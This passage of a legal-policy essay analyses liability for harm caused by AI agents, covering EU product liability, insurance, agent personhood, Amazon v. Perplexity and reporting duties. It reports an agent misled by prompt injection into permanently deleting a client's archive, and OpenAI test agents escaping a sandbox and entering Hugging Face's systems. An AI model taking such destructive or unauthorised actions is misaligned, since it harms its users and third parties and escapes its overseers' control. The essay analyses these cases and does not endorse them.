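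A deployer doesn't need to understand the model to limit the damage, though. The studio could have given the agent a copy of the archive and kept the originals, as it might with a temporary worker it hardly knew. Making deployers pay gives them a reason to take such precautions. The rule would be harsher on a private person whose shopping agent makes a mistake, because she has less knowledge, no staff and usually no business insurance.

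The studio could try to recover the money from the agent provider, but the provider's terms may prevent this. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its agent causes. If such terms are common and courts enforce them, the employer rule would leave most losses with the firms that know least about the product.

A provider can also count as a representative of its customers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its applicant-screening software. The judge did not decide the claim itself.

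Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act, the US Senate bill on shopping agents, does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one far more expensive than she expected, existing law would determine whether she must pay. The bill also does not specify who bears the losses when hidden instructions mislead an agent.

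### The provider and its defective product

Under product liability, a maker is responsible for harm caused by an unsafe product even if it was not careless. The best reason to apply this rule to agents is that the provider can fix a fault for all customers at once and spread the cost of the remaining accidents through its prices.

The EU is taking this approach in its revised Product Liability Directive, which became law in 2024 and must be written into national law by member states by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that a recent correction clarified, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition*. The 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products, but an update that substantially changes an older agent can bring it under the new rules, according to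 the directive's preamble.

Some member states were readier than others in early December. Germany had published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. Austria had consulted on a draft, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that no government bill was in parliament five days before the deadline. A directive generally creates no duties between private parties until a state transposes it into national law. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may therefore have to rely on the old law for a time, though courts must interpret it in line with the directive where they can.

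Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however the provider supplies it, including through the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts consider security when deciding whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer's liability is not reduced if a hacker exploited the weakness. The agent provider therefore could not escape liability by blaming whoever wrote the malicious page.

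The hotel still couldn't use the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive covers lost data only if nobody used it professionally. A couple who lost wedding pictures they kept only for private use could claim. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA points out, so many of the most likely mistakes by purchasing and payment agents fall outside Europe's main new liability law. For example, a consumer whose agent orders 400 boxes of paper or pays the same bill twice would have to rely on contract or negligence law.

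The provider's strongest defence is that no known training method completely prevents prompt injection, so some rate of failure might be normal rather than a defect. But the legal test is what safety people can reasonably expect from the whole product. The provider could have moved deleted files to a recovery folder for 30 days, as ordinary software has done for decades. The directive also lets manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable with the knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This argument would fail here because prompt injection is well known.

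Other firms in the chain can be liable too. If the model is defective, its provider may be liable as a component manufacturer. An online platform is liable if it presents a product in a way that would make a consumer think it came from the platform, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). In some circumstances, a platform is also liable if it fails to identify a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. Someone who publishes a free skill outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds the skill into a commercial agent may be liable for it.

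Britain may follow. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The proposal is not law and is open for consultation until 14 January 2027.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any loss that national law recognises. The directive could have covered the hotel, but its disclosure rule would not have applied to an agent that sorts photographs.

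The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing AI liability rules back.

Italy has filled part of the gap with its own law. Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. An agent provider that sells across Europe may therefore be easier to sue in Italy than in Austria, and such differences are one reason the Commission wanted common rules.

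### Liability for the safeguard that failed

Each firm could instead be liable for the failed safeguards it controlled. The agent provider would be liable for allowing permanent deletion without approval, the studio for the missing backup, and the marketplace for ignoring a complaint. This rule comes closest to the test of knowledge and control that Reed and colleagues borrow, and it gives each firm a reason to fix what it can.

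Its main weakness is that several safeguards often fail together. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the hotel's €30,000 loss to the agent provider, 30% to the studio, and 10% each to the marketplace and the model provider. If each has to pay only its own share and the agent provider is bankrupt, the hotel loses €15,000. The hotel would also have to prove what went wrong inside four firms.

The law can solve the first problem by letting the hotel collect the full amount from any liable firm, which can then recover the other firms' shares from them. The remaining firms would cover the bankrupt provider's €15,000, which is fairer than leaving the hotel with the loss. EU product liability already works this way when several firms are liable for the same damage.

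Disclosure helps claimants prove their case. Under Germany's new act, a court can order third parties such as suppliers, software companies and market surveillance authorities to produce evidence. The couple with the wedding pictures might obtain the model provider's logs this way. If the defendant refuses a disclosure order, the court presumes the product was defective. The court makes no such presumption when a third party refuses, and a third party may withhold evidence to protect its trade secrets, so a model provider still has ways to keep its records private.

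Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies a similar idea to regulatory duties. It treats a firm as the provider if the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or, as a deployer, turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The rule is already law, but the duties it transfers do not apply to the listed uses until December 2027. The rule makes sense because the last firm to change an agent may know things about it that the original provider does not.

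Article 25 would not help the hotel, since sorting photographs isn't a high-risk use. It doesn't decide who pays damages, but it can influence that decision, because a court applying the Product Liability Directive will presume a defect if a product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. The directive's rule on branding is broader, and treats a firm that sells an agent under its own name as the manufacturer even if the agent isn't high-risk.

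### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

A legislature could make the providers of agents that delete files or move money pay for any damage the agents cause, regardless of fault or defect, and require them to carry insurance. The hotel would then get its €30,000 within weeks, without having to argue about safeguards. Insurers would charge more for an agent without a recovery folder, which would give providers a reason to add one even if no regulator inspected them.

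Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since 2021, uses a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. The motor insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability with compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but its resolution was not binding, and the Commission's 2022 proposal included neither measure. Italy's new decree lets victims claim directly from a firm's liability insurer, which helps only if the firm has a policy that covers the loss.

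Insurers may not be able to price the risk. Suppose one agent in 10,000 causes a €30,000 loss each year. The expected cost is €3 per agent, so 100,000 agents would bring in €300,000 a year in premiums, before the insurer's expenses. Those premiums are enough if the accidents are independent. But if many of the agents use the same model, one malicious page could mislead 5,000 of them in a day and cause €150 million in losses, or 500 years of premiums. This is a systemic risk in the broad sense, and insurers have noticed it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

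American nuclear operators insure against rare disasters by buying private cover up to a limit and jointly funding a pool for larger losses. Agent providers could do the same, with model providers contributing the most because their models create the shared weakness. The cost would still keep some small developers out of the market, so it would be sensible to require insurance only for agents that can cause large losses. A studio could then choose a cheaper, uninsured agent that can read its archive but not delete anything.

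### Agents as legal persons

Finally, the agent itself could owe the damages. A company can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, though it has no mind or body either. If every agent had to hold some assets in its own name, a victim could claim against those assets even when nobody could find the operator.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 it concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Ruan has revived part of the idea in a working paper on agents as legally identifiable business entities. These agents would put up tokens as security and lose them for misconduct. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose own token would serve as the security, so the foundation has an interest in the proposal.

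An agent owns only what somebody gives it, and the people behind it have an incentive to give it little. If the studio's agent had €500, the hotel would get only €500. A legislator could require the agent to hold €50,000, but the provider or the studio would have to supply the money, so the arrangement would amount to insurance with extra administration. It is also unclear whether the legal person would be the product, each session, or each running copy, and the studio's copy might have existed for only ten minutes.

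Legal personality for AI agents would also give firms back an excuse that recent law has taken away. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, similarly bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

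AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. If the hotel sued in California, the agent provider could still argue that it could not have foreseen the deletion, or that most of the blame belongs to the studio for keeping no backup.

No single theory works for every agent, but the theories can be combined reasonably well. For the deleted pictures, the best arrangement would let the hotel claim from the studio, with which it has a contract, and let the studio recover from the agent provider even if the provider's terms exclude this. Compulsory insurance would make sense for more powerful agents. There is little reason to give agents legal personality as well.

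### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have only begun to decide whether an agent's acts count as the provider's or the user's. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

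On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought it decisive that Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, using their own computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects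 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision supports treating the deployer as the one who acts, but only on the question of who "accesses" a computer. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims for damages. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that a provider that does enough to help its users might still become the legally relevant actor, though nobody knows how much help is enough. The ruling may also give less protection to a provider that runs the agent on its own servers, because the customers in this case had used their own computers.

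The decision could also harm users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who sends an agent to the shop may be breaking her own contract. Amazon now relies more on such terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a popup telling customers that the agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

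At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). There was still no final judgment.

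### Break-ins that nobody intended

In the Amazon case, customers at least wanted the assistant to visit the shop. Hacking laws are harder to apply when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that to win a civil claim like Amazon's under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The criminal offence also requires intentional access. If an agent is only a tool, a court has to look for that intention among the firm's people. OpenAI's engineers ran the agents, so there is no separate customer to blame, but no public evidence shows that any of them wanted the agents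 to enter Hugging Face. Letting capable agents attempt cyberattacks in a leaky test environment may have been reckless, but recklessness would not meet the Act's requirement of intention. Similarly, the basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised.

Prosecutors would have a stronger case if engineers discovered that agents were inside another company's systems and left them running, because the firm would then know what its tool was doing. A firm that deliberately avoided looking at its alerts might also have trouble claiming ignorance, although prosecutors would have to prove more than poor monitoring. Evidence that the firm knew its agents had escaped a sandbox would help prosecutors, but it would not by itself prove that anyone intended a break-in elsewhere.

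A June 2026 executive order, which binds federal agencies rather than companies, directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. Perez describes this power as retrospective and criminal. Prosecutors must still prove intent, so the power is better suited to a thief who directs an agent than to a laboratory that loses control of one.

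Legislators could make it a crime to run dangerous agents without basic safeguards, whatever the agents then do. Italy's decree creates such an offence for omitting mandatory safety measures or human oversight in high-risk systems, if the omission endangers life or safety. The decree is in force, but the EU's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so prosecutors may have little to enforce. Criminal law should remain limited to serious recklessness, or engineers will be afraid to record honest mistakes. Hugging Face would not need a new crime to seek compensation, since negligence claims do not require intent.

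### Liability for failing to halt or report

Suppose the agent provider learned on Monday that the malicious page had caused deletions at three other customers. It could have switched off the agent's delete function within an hour, but waited because a large client was using it. The agent deleted the hotel's pictures on Thursday. The provider knew about the danger and could have stopped it, so it should have to pay for all the damage a reasonable halt would have prevented, even if its original design was acceptable.

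The Product Liability Directive partly leads to this result. Manufacturers normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if it results from software or a missing safety update within their control. Matheson notes that a product stays within a manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still update it, and the provider of a hosted agent nearly always can. But the directive covers only certain claimants and losses, and it does not cover the hotel.

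It is harder to claim damages for a failure to report, because the hotel would have to show that a warning would have prevented its losses. The studio might have stopped the agent, or it might have ignored the email. Courts could presume that a timely warning would have prevented later losses and let the provider prove otherwise. That seems fair because the provider's silence created the uncertainty. The duty to report should also cover dangers that the provider would have noticed with reasonable monitoring.

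Current reporting laws mostly rely on fines. Under California's SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and victims have no right to sue over a missing report. Fines alone may get a large developer to report if it wants good relations with the state, but they don't compensate victims, such as a hotel harmed by an agent.

If a provider owes only damages, hiding a fault can cost it less than reporting it. Suppose a fault in an agent destroys ten customers' archives a day, each worth €30,000. If the provider reports the fault on the first day and stops the agent, ten victims claim a total of €300,000. If it says nothing for five days and then quietly repairs the fault, there are 50 victims, but perhaps only one in ten discovers the cause and sues, so the provider pays €150,000. The penalty for silence would have to average more than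 €150,000 to make reporting cheaper. If the authorities catch only half of silent providers, the fine has to exceed €300,000.

Prompt reporting should therefore reduce fines but not compensation. The provider's honesty does not reduce the hotel's loss, so lowering damages would reward the provider at the hotel's expense. EU data protection law already separates the two. Authorities consider whether a firm reported its own violation when they set a fine, but people harmed by the violation keep their right to compensation. A related rule in American courts generally prevents lawyers from using a later repair as evidence that a product was defective. Legislators could extend this rule to prompt warnings, so that if a provider told the studio about the malicious page on Monday, the hotel's lawyer could not use that warning as evidence against the provider.
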